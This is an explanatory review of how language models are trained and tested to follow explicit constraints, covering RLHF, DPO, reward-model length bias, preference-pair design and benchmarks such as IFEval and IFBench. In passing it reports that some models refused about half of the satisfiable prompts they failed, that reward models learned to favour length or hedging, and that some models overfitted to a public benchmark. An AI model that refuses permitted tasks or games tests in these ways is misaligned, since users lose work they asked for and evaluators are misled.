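Labellers found that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and were less likely to attempt the wrong task. The constraint result is rough because it pools models of all sizes and the labellers recorded a single yes or no per answer, however many constraints the prompt had. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the text provided, 21% of the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

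The training also made the model worse at some older tests, an effect the researchers called an "alignment tax". The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
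| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the loss in translation and on SQuADv2, but the model trained only on demonstrations already showed nearly all of the loss on DROP. The last column shows InstructGPT, the version that the researchers also trained to predict text from GPT-3's original training data alongside each PPO update. This recovered much of what was lost without lowering the labellers' preference for the answers. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, failed to restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. So the penalty limits how far the model drifts, but it doesn't reliably protect particular abilities.

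Another side effect was hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed relevant factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had asked labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly even when the answer was obvious.

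### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

PPO training uses up to four large networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs only two. It trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss about as simple as the one used to train the reward model, and it generates no text during training.

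The derivation starts from the objective above. For a given prompt, define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression into the objective turns it into

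β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.8 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e⁸, or about 3,000.

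This formula alone is of little use, because nobody can sum over all possible answers to find Z(x). But the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the expression for r into the reward-model loss, and writing the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

L = − log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

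The policy now acts as its own reward model. An answer's implied reward is β times its log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Partway through, with β at 0.1, the fluent council summary might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference. The stilted one might have a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The margin would then be 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the fluent summary is better and a loss of 0.47.

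Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability that the policy still gives to the wrong order, 38% in the example, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Larger and more careful comparisons came later.

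### Why both answers can become less probable

DPO and PPO share an objective but learn from different text. PPO trains on answers that the policy has just written. In its basic form, DPO is offline, meaning it uses a fixed set of answer pairs collected before training began. The instruction-tuned model or another model may have written them. For pairs from another source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the chosen answers, so that it better resembles whatever produced them. Developers can also run DPO on-policy by periodically sampling new answers from the current policy, labelling them and continuing training.

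The source of the pairs matters in DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 0.5, and so do −1 and −6. In the second case the chosen answer is only 37% as probable as it was before training, yet the loss is the same. When both answers become less probable, other answers must become more probable, including ones that nobody has compared.

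DPO can make the chosen answers less probable, as well as the rejected ones. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The probability of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell along with that of the rejected ones, while the two unseen answers became more probable. They give two reasons. First, when the loss is written in terms of the two probabilities, its slope is steeper for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, by a factor equal to the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected one's. Once the rejected answer is ten times less probable, the slope is ten times steeper, so training comes to mainly suppress the rejected answer. Second, the two answers usually share many words and phrases, so suppressing the rejected answer also makes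 the chosen one less probable.

The sharing of words probably matters more than the imbalance in slopes, which exists only for raw probabilities. In log-probabilities, the two pushes are equal. Either way, on-policy pairs are less affected. The policy wrote the rejected answer recently, so that answer's probability starts higher and takes longer to collapse. Yan and colleagues also propose weighting the two pushes differently, or adding the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the chosen answer, which directly penalizes any fall in its probability.

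### One label for the whole answer

The more basic problem for someone who wants the model to obey constraints is that each label is a single judgement covering everything in both answers. In the council pair, the labeller chose the fluent summary, which breaks the ban on commas. Every method described so far will then make that summary more likely, including its comma, and make the only summary that followed the prompt less likely. If the labeller had chosen the stilted summary, training would have favoured phrasing such as "Library closure occurs on Mondays" in writing for residents.

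If labellers consistently mark down forbidden commas across enough pairs, the reward model can learn to score answers with commas lower when the prompt bans them. But any particular constraint comes up in few pairs, while fluency varies in nearly all of them. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) formalises the problem. It uses a separate scorer to measure how well each answer meets a criterion such as a length limit, and defines a pair as in conflict when the chosen answer scores worse than the rejected one. DPO on such pairs can make the policy's answers less compliant, which the paper calls "constraint drift".

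Tests suggest that reward models are weak at this. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to real users' prompts. For each of 160 prompts, they collected one answer that complied and three that did not. They used code to determine compliance and checked by hand that complying had not spoiled the answer. A reward model passes if it gives the compliant answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, and several other leading reward models scored around 40%. On a similar test of whether answers stay on topic, the Skywork model scored 98.4%.

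The most likely explanation is that these models barely detect the constraints, rather than detecting a violation and giving more weight to other qualities. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a test on 842 instructions, each with about five constraints. A single model wrote all the answers to any one instruction, and two answers were compared only where one met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. Annotators removed pairs in which the less compliant answer was better written or the two differed a lot in style, so style had largely been ruled out as an explanation for the results. The rankings from dedicated reward models still had almost no relation to the correct ones. The Skywork model again did best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.133, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

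General language models did better as judges, especially when they checked constraints one at a time. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored 0.270 when it compared whole answers and 0.422 when it worked through a checklist. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 and 0.572, and people using the checklist scored 0.755. The gain from the checklist was greatest for the models that were worse at finding the constraints on their own.

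### Length bias

Length is the best-studied case of a reward model learning the wrong thing from whole-answer labels, and it is directly relevant to any prompt with a word limit. Labellers tend to choose longer answers, often for good reasons, since a longer answer may contain more information. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward length itself, even when the extra words add nothing useful.

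Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences, then grouped answers from before and after training by length. If training had improved the answers in other ways, the later ones should score higher within each group. When answers of similar length were compared, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained for questions answered from the web, compared with 27% for general dialogue and 53% for technical questions. The average answer to the web questions grew from 100 tokens to 230 during training.

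They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. In simulated preference tests against the instruction-tuned model, this policy won 56% of comparisons on web questions and 64% on dialogue, while ordinary PPO won 58% and 63%. The judges were OpenAI models and may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the instruction-tuned model produced longer text on the web questions and won only 48%. The KL penalty also seems to have mattered. Without it, the length-only policy's win rate on dialogue fell from 64% to 51%, perhaps because the penalty had forced the policy to fill the extra length with sensible text.

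Developers have since tried to remove length bias, with mixed success. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork family, on school mathematics. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wordier correct version of about 480 words, and an incorrect answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured wordy answers, as expected, but several newer ones had the opposite bias, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the newer models' training data had been selected to remove the preference for length.

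Their own remedy is to find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones, and subtract it before the model computes the score. This narrowed the gap without making the model less accurate. Changing the data has done more harm. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, the reward model's accuracy on web questions fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a later study in which two such corrections lowered accuracy overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

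The right length for a response depends on the prompt, so no fixed length bias in a reward model can be right. A reward model that scores shorter responses higher would suit the council's 60-word limit but fail the next user, who wants at least 500 words.

### Pairs that differ in one constraint

Because one preference label can cover many differences between two answers, developers can build pairs that differ in little besides the feature they want to train. For the council prompt, the chosen answer could contain the sentence "Libraries will close on Mondays but bus routes will stay the same", and the rejected answer could be identical except for a comma after "Mondays". Both are equally fluent, so the label can only reflect the comma.

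The mathematics of DPO makes such a pair more precise than it looks. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the tokens before the comma are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their contributions cancel exactly. Only the choice between "but" and a comma remains, plus small differences in the words after it. However, the two answers share almost all their words, and Yan and colleagues blame this similarity for both answers becoming less probable, so these pairs may need more protection against that effect.

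Developers make preference pairs in several ways. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model for which people wrote and labeled the pairs for constraints, and it singles out length control as a success.

 

Most teams automate the work. *VCIFBench* (2026), which covers questions about videos, used a model to break one constraint in a compliant answer while keeping the rest. Sometimes the model made only a superficial change that broke no constraint, and people had to repair those pairs by hand.

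Another way to build preference pairs is to sample many answers to each prompt and check them with code. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the chosen answer meets every constraint in the prompt and the rejected one misses at least one. This gave pairs for 31,751 prompts, but pairs were hard to find because most models succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so many prompts yield only passes or only failures. The two answers in a pair may also differ in much more than whether they meet the constraints.

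*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods from 2025 that aim for smaller differences between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. SPaR has the model correct its own non-compliant answer and uses the uncorrected version as the rejected answer. MuSC deletes some of the constraints from the prompt and uses the answer to the shortened prompt as the rejected one. IOPO changes a constraint so that the answer to the changed prompt contradicts the original prompt.

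Their own method, CRPL, changes one constraint at a time in one of three ways. It might change the council's limit of 60 words to "at most 80 words", which allows everything the original did and more; to "between 40 and 80 words", which overlaps with the original; or to "at least 70 words", which rules out every length the original allowed. A 75-word summary is then a rejected answer for the original prompt and a chosen one for any of the altered prompts. If the shorter answer were always the chosen one in training, the model could learn to be brief regardless of the prompt.

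A language model writes a separate piece of code to check answers against each constraint. Compared with the official test, these checks wrongly passed none of 108 test answers and wrongly rejected 15. A language model judging each answer as a whole wrongly passed 4 and wrongly rejected 29.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 12,000 pairs from each method. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint. IFBench is newer and harder than IFEval, and both use code to check responses. FollowBench uses a judge model for constraints such as style.

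| Source of the pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Passing and failing answers, sampled | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 |
| Student's answers corrected by a teacher | 74.1 | 27.6 | 51.6 |
| CRPL, from IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| CRPL, from IFBench prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |

CRPL did much better than sampling alone, although both took their chosen answers from the same strong model, DeepSeek V3.1, so the way the pairs were built mattered. The jump to 90.7% is less impressive than it looks because that model's training pairs came from the other four-fifths of IFEval's own prompts. When one constraint in the test prompts was altered, the same model met all the constraints only 62.5% to 68.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 58.8% for the starting model. The gains of 5 to 8 points on IFBench and FollowBench are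 probably a better guide to what the method adds.

Some of the improvement also came from DeepSeek's answers. In an on-policy version, where the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, the IFEval score rose only to 76.9%, although the IFBench score was still good at 33.3%.

Even with better pairs, DPO still learns from comparisons when a constraint could be checked directly. *STAIF* (2026) therefore splits training by type of constraint. It first applies DPO to constraints that need a reader's judgement, such as tone. It then uses reinforcement learning with verifiers for constraints that code can check, on the grounds that preferences provide too weak a signal for these.

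## Scoring a response to several constraints

Before testing or rewarding a model for following an instruction, people have to break the instruction into separate checks. For the council prompt, a short program can check all four constraints: three sentences, at most 60 words, "budget" twice and no commas. A person or a judge model has to check the request itself, which they can do by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Does the text summarise the report?" and "Would a resident understand it?"

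Even the four easy checks involve decisions. "Twice" could mean exactly twice or at least twice, and the programmer has to decide whether "budgets" counts. A program that counts full stops will find an extra sentence in "St. Mary's library will close." Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the most popular test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They concede that a program can rarely verify an instruction with complete certainty. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold make an exact comparison fail.

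### Scoring two answers

Suppose a model writes this answer to the council prompt, with its opening remark on a separate line:

> Sure, here is a summary:
>
> The council will cut its budget by four per cent next year. Libraries will close on Mondays but bus routes will stay the same. Residents can comment on the budget until 30 June.

A second model writes the fluent summary from the previous section:

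> The council plans to cut its budget by four per cent next year, so libraries will close on Mondays. Bus routes will not change. You can send in your views on the budget until 30 June.

Strict matching runs each check on the answer exactly as written. Zhou, Lu and colleagues added loose matching to deal with cases like the bold sentence. It runs each check on eight versions of the answer. One is the original, and the others come from removing the asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination. The answer passes a check if any version meets the constraint.

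| Check | First answer, strict | First answer, loose | Second answer, strict | Second answer, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| At most 60 words | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "Budget" twice | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No commas | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Share of constraints met | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| All constraints met | no | yes | no | no |

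Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer to prompt i meets constraint j and 0 otherwise, and prompt i has nᵢ constraints, then over m prompts

constraint-level accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ nᵢ

prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 0 if any constraint fails. Under strict matching, the two answers together score 75% at constraint level and 0% at prompt level. Under loose matching, they score 87.5% at constraint level and 50% at prompt level.

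The appropriate score depends on how the answer will be used. A press officer can delete "Sure, here is a summary:", but a program that posts the text directly to the council's website would publish it. Loose matching can also pass answers that should fail. If the first answer had ended with a fourth sentence, on a separate line, inviting residents to phone the council, loose matching would have ignored it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues warn of the same problem with word limits and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

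Different constraints can also pass on different versions of the answer. Suppose the first line were "Sure, here is the budget summary:" and the rest used "budget" only once. The full answer would pass the check on "budget", and the version without the first line would pass the check on commas. The answer would then get full marks, although no version meets both constraints.

The choice between strict and loose matching affects the score less than the choice between prompt level and constraint level. When Zhou, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it scored 76.9% at prompt level with strict matching and 79.3% with loose matching. At constraint level, it scored 83.6% with strict matching and 85.4% with loose matching.

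Some tests use a score between the two levels. *CFBench* (2024) divides requirements into primary and secondary. An answer passes if it meets all the primary requirements and more than 60% of the secondary ones. The researchers based this threshold on what users said they would tolerate. On the harder half of the test, DeepSeek-V3 met 83% of constraints on average, passed 62% of prompts by this standard, and met every constraint in only 46%.

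### Why all-or-nothing scores fall as constraints are added

If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and success on one has no bearing on the others, it meets all n constraints with probability pⁿ. For a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time, this gives:

| Number of constraints | Chance of meeting all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

The prompt-level score can drop steeply as constraints are added, even if the model meets each one as reliably as before. To meet all 20 constraints 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one 99.7% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Eliav that gave five models up to 160 rules at once. At 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. The formula gives a similar result, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than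 2% of the time (0.95⁸⁰).

But independence is only a rough assumption. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested it by attaching one to ten constraints to each of 216 tasks from IFEval, using only combinations that a single answer could satisfy. They first measured how often a model met each constraint when it was the only one, then multiplied these rates to predict prompt-level accuracy. The predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points for five constraints and 34 for ten. When they instead multiplied success rates measured with all the constraints present, the error fell to 4 and 2 points.

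Adding constraints makes each one harder to meet, but multiplying the lower rates still gives a good estimate of how often a response meets all of them. The drop for a single constraint can be large. In a companion test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%.

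Failures can also cluster in certain prompts, which makes the prompt-level score higher than the formula predicts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, report that GPT-4 met 72.3% of constraints in prompts with five of them. If the failures were independent, it would have met all five in about 20% of prompts, but it did so in 61.9%. Some prompts were probably much harder than others and accounted for most of the failures. Meeting one constraint can also make it easier to meet another in the same prompt. For example, a three-sentence summary is likely to stay under 60 words.

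### What the main tests measure

IFEval's 25 types of constraint include sentence counts, word counts, keyword frequency and a ban on commas, so it covers the council prompt's constraints almost exactly. Its developers attached randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand. Its main limitation is that it doesn't check an answer's content. Harada and colleagues point out that it also can't isolate the effect of adding constraints, because its three-constraint prompts use different tasks from its one-constraint prompts.

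FollowBench keeps the task fixed and adds one constraint per level. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on for five levels. It reports the share of individual constraints met (the soft satisfaction rate), the share of prompts whose constraints are all met (the hard satisfaction rate), and the number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from the first ("consistent satisfaction levels"). GPT-4 averaged 3.3 consistent levels, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that even the best models could follow only about three added constraints.

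The limit is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. A model that fails level 1 and passes the other four scores 0, and models often passed a higher level after failing a lower one. When GPT-4 failed a level, it also failed every higher level only 42.2% of the time. The model writes a new answer at each level, so chance probably explains some of these later passes, and errors by the judge may explain others.

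In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts split each instruction into yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the reviews' main points. The questions cover content as well as form, and they make people's judgements more consistent. When three experts rated answers from 1 to 5, their agreement on which of two answers was better had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they answered the separate questions, kappa was 0.53.

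InFoBench's score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the share of questions answered "yes" across the whole test. This can make a model look more reliable than it is. GPT-4 satisfied 89.1% of the requirements in the harder half, which averages 6.3 requirements per instruction. If satisfying one requirement didn't affect its chance of satisfying another, it would have fully satisfied only about 48% of the instructions.

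The tests so far treat constraints as a flat list, but real instructions often have steps and conditions. The council prompt might include the instruction "If the report raises council tax, begin with the new rate; otherwise begin with the library closures." *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which includes such conditions, sequences of tasks, and combinations of the two. A model that picks the wrong branch of a condition gets no credit for any constraint that depends on that choice, and a model that fails one step of a sequence gets no credit for the later steps. GPT-4 scored 88.1% on flat lists and 67.5% on instructions that combined sequences with conditions.

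A model can also pick the correct branch by luck, so the researchers grouped versions of the same instruction in which different branches were correct. A model got credit for a group only if it got every version completely right. With nested conditions, GPT-4 did this for 14.9% of the groups.

IFBench was designed to test whether models can follow kinds of constraint they haven't practised. Its developers collected ideas for constraints from users and wrote others themselves, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added these constraints to unpublished prompts from real users. In one version of the test, the model has already answered the prompt and must rewrite its answer to meet the constraint. No prompt has more than two constraints, so the test shows little about how models handle many at once.

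| Test | Size | Constraints per prompt | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts, 25 constraint types | 1 to 3 | Code |
| FollowBench | 820 instructions | 1 to 5 | Code for closed questions, GPT-4 for open ones |
| InFoBench | 500 instructions, 2,250 questions | 4.5 on average | GPT-4 |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 instructions, 5,306 questions | 4.2 on average | GPT-4 and code |
| IFBench | 300 prompts, 58 constraint types | 1 or 2 | Code |

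### Verifiers and judges

A verifier gives the same result every time and takes very little compute. Its mistakes, such as the one about St. Mary's library, are easy to find and fix. But it can only check form, so an answer with no substance can get full marks. A judge model can assess whether a summary is accurate or suits its readers, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Early tests of GPT-4 as a judge were encouraging. On 50 InFoBench instructions, its answers matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Using GPT-4 cost $19, while the experts would have cost about $1,400. On FollowBench, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 88% of 100 cases when its prompt showed how the instruction had grown one constraint at a time. Without that history, agreement fell to 79%. Agreement was only 67% when GPT-4 scored overall quality out of 10 and the researchers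 counted any score above 5 as meeting every constraint.

Judges do worst on the constraints that code handles well. Wen, Ke and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82% of the time on questions that a rule could settle, such as those about length or keywords. When GPT-4 only extracted the relevant part of the answer and code did the checking, agreement rose to 95%. On open-ended questions, where code could not help, agreement was 86%.

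The mistakes also add up over a long list. If a judge is right about each constraint 90% of the time, it will get all ten verdicts right in about 35% of cases. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of code and found that its errors were mostly in the model's favour:

| Constraints in the prompt | Answers that met all of them, by code | Answers that met all of them, by GPT-4o |
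|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

In both rows, GPT-4o must have passed more than half of the answers that broke a constraint. Its scores also do not show most of the decline between five constraints and ten.

More recent judges still fall short of people. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator, and 0.94 between two human annotators. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels for Gemma-4-31b, a current open-weight judge. The F1 score combines how many cases of a label the judge finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

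*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where judges go wrong. People labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of seven judge models. The judges agreed with people on 77% to 86% of constraints, but a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85%, because 555 of the labels were "met".

A fairer measure is the F1 score averaged over the three labels, which would be 0.31 for a judge that labelled every constraint "met". The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.64, so it detected many of the failures. But all the judges were much better at recognising met constraints than missed ones, and they often marked a partly met constraint as met.

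Verdicts also changed from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues put the same question to each judge five times with random sampling. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on about 5% of constraints and GPT-5.2 on about 15%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did so on 24%. A difference of a point or two between models on a judged test may therefore mean very little.

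It makes sense to use code for whatever a rule can check and the judge for everything else, as ComplexBench does. For the council prompt, code would check the four constraints and the judge would decide whether the text is an accurate summary that residents can follow.

### Overfitting to IFEval

IFEval has a fixed list of 25 constraint types, each with public checking code, so it is easy to train for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* notes that many developers did so, mostly by generating training data aimed at precise instructions. NVIDIA, for example, combined machine-written instructions with IFEval's constraint types to train Nemotron-4 340B. By 2025, many leading models scored over 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

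Most models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. IFBench's developers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning to meet its particular constraints without becoming equally good at following precise instructions in general.

The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the developers also chose constraints for their difficulty. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a person who has practised neither. Small changes to IFEval provide better evidence. For example, Li and colleagues trained a model on pairs from IFEval prompts, and it scored far lower once they altered one constraint in the test prompts.

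Kutomanov describes a similar experiment by Dong and colleagues, who wrote several close variants of each IFEval task and gave a model credit only if it passed them all. Scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 61.8% for others. Some of this drop again comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since even a model with no overfitting would fail some variants by chance. The large differences between models are harder to explain that way, because many had similar scores on the original test.

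IFBench scores have risen since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed the test, reported a top score of 82.9%. The test's constraints and checking code are public, so the increase could come from better instruction following, training on similar constraints, or both. Testing the same models on new constraints would help distinguish these explanations.

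## Where trained models still miss constraints

In 2022, InstructGPT's developers found that the model struggled with several constraints at once and with single constraints that are hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. They did not suggest a cause.

Models have improved much since then, and the best can now include thousands of required words in a single text. But they often fail when a prompt combines six or seven constraints of different kinds, or when the constraints must hold throughout a long conversation or coding session.

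### Long lists of required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which tests whether a model can write a business report that includes every word on a list. The lists had 10 to 500 words taken from American company filings, and a program checked the reports for exact matches. Twenty models each wrote five reports per list length. The table gives the average percentage of required words that four of the models included.

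| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason before answering, stayed close to perfect on lists of up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined more steadily, while GPT-4o missed half the words at 100. No model beat Gemini's 68.9% at 500. As the lists grew, models mostly left words out altogether, though they sometimes used a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

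In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models scored much as they had before, but newer ones included all 500 words. Arize needed a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, where GPT-5.5 still included 99%. Arize says the limit rose from 200–300 instructions to about 2,000, but the newer models' limits ranged from about 750 to more than 9,000.

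Some failures had little to do with losing track of the list. A safety filter blocked many prompts to Claude because a long list of words easily includes a combination that looks dangerous. Arize removed suspicious words and retried. When the list exceeded 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

A required word is one of the easiest constraints to follow. The model can include it anywhere, nothing it writes later can undo it, and it rarely interferes with the next word on the list. By contrast, a single comma anywhere breaks the council prompt's ban on commas. Arize concedes that its result does not prove that models would follow 2,000 instructions of other kinds.

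### A few constraints of different kinds

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints of 36 possible types in one prompt. One example calls for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Code checked every constraint, and another program discarded combinations it identified as impossible.

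GPT-5.5 again did best, but it met all the constraints less than half the time when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. The two tests are scored differently: Arize counted the share of words included, while Vasileva counted fully compliant answers. But even when each constraint was scored separately, GPT-5.5 averaged only 79.8% on Vasileva's test, so the kind of constraint evidently matters much more than the number.

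When a prompt had eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, and 5.7% of answers met all eight. These averages probably make current models look worse than they are. Many of the constraints are hard even alone. For example, models wrote a sentence that correctly gives its own word count only 22% of the time. Some models also ran out of room to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

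### Constraints on a section and on the whole answer

Some constraints apply to only part of an answer. The council's press officer might want a summary without commas, followed by a table of library opening hours. Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 writing tasks, to compare such constraints with ones that apply to the whole document. In its structured tasks, the prompt contains an outline and each constraint applies to one section. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to explain how the championships began, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. The scoring program checks only that section for these things. The flat tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document, as in most of IFEval.

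Code checks the language, the use of capitals, and the number of emoji or keywords. A judge model checks the content and any required tables, lists or code. The score is the share of constraints met, except that in structured tasks 10% of it depends on following the outline.

The researchers also varied density, the number of constraints per section. In the sparsest structured tasks, a constrained section has up to two constraints for code to check and up to two for the judge. In the densest, it has up to four of each. Flat tasks have at most ten constraints in total.

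| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short document, lowest density | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Short document, highest density | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Long document, lowest density | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Long document, highest density | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Flat, fewer constraints | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Flat, more constraints | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

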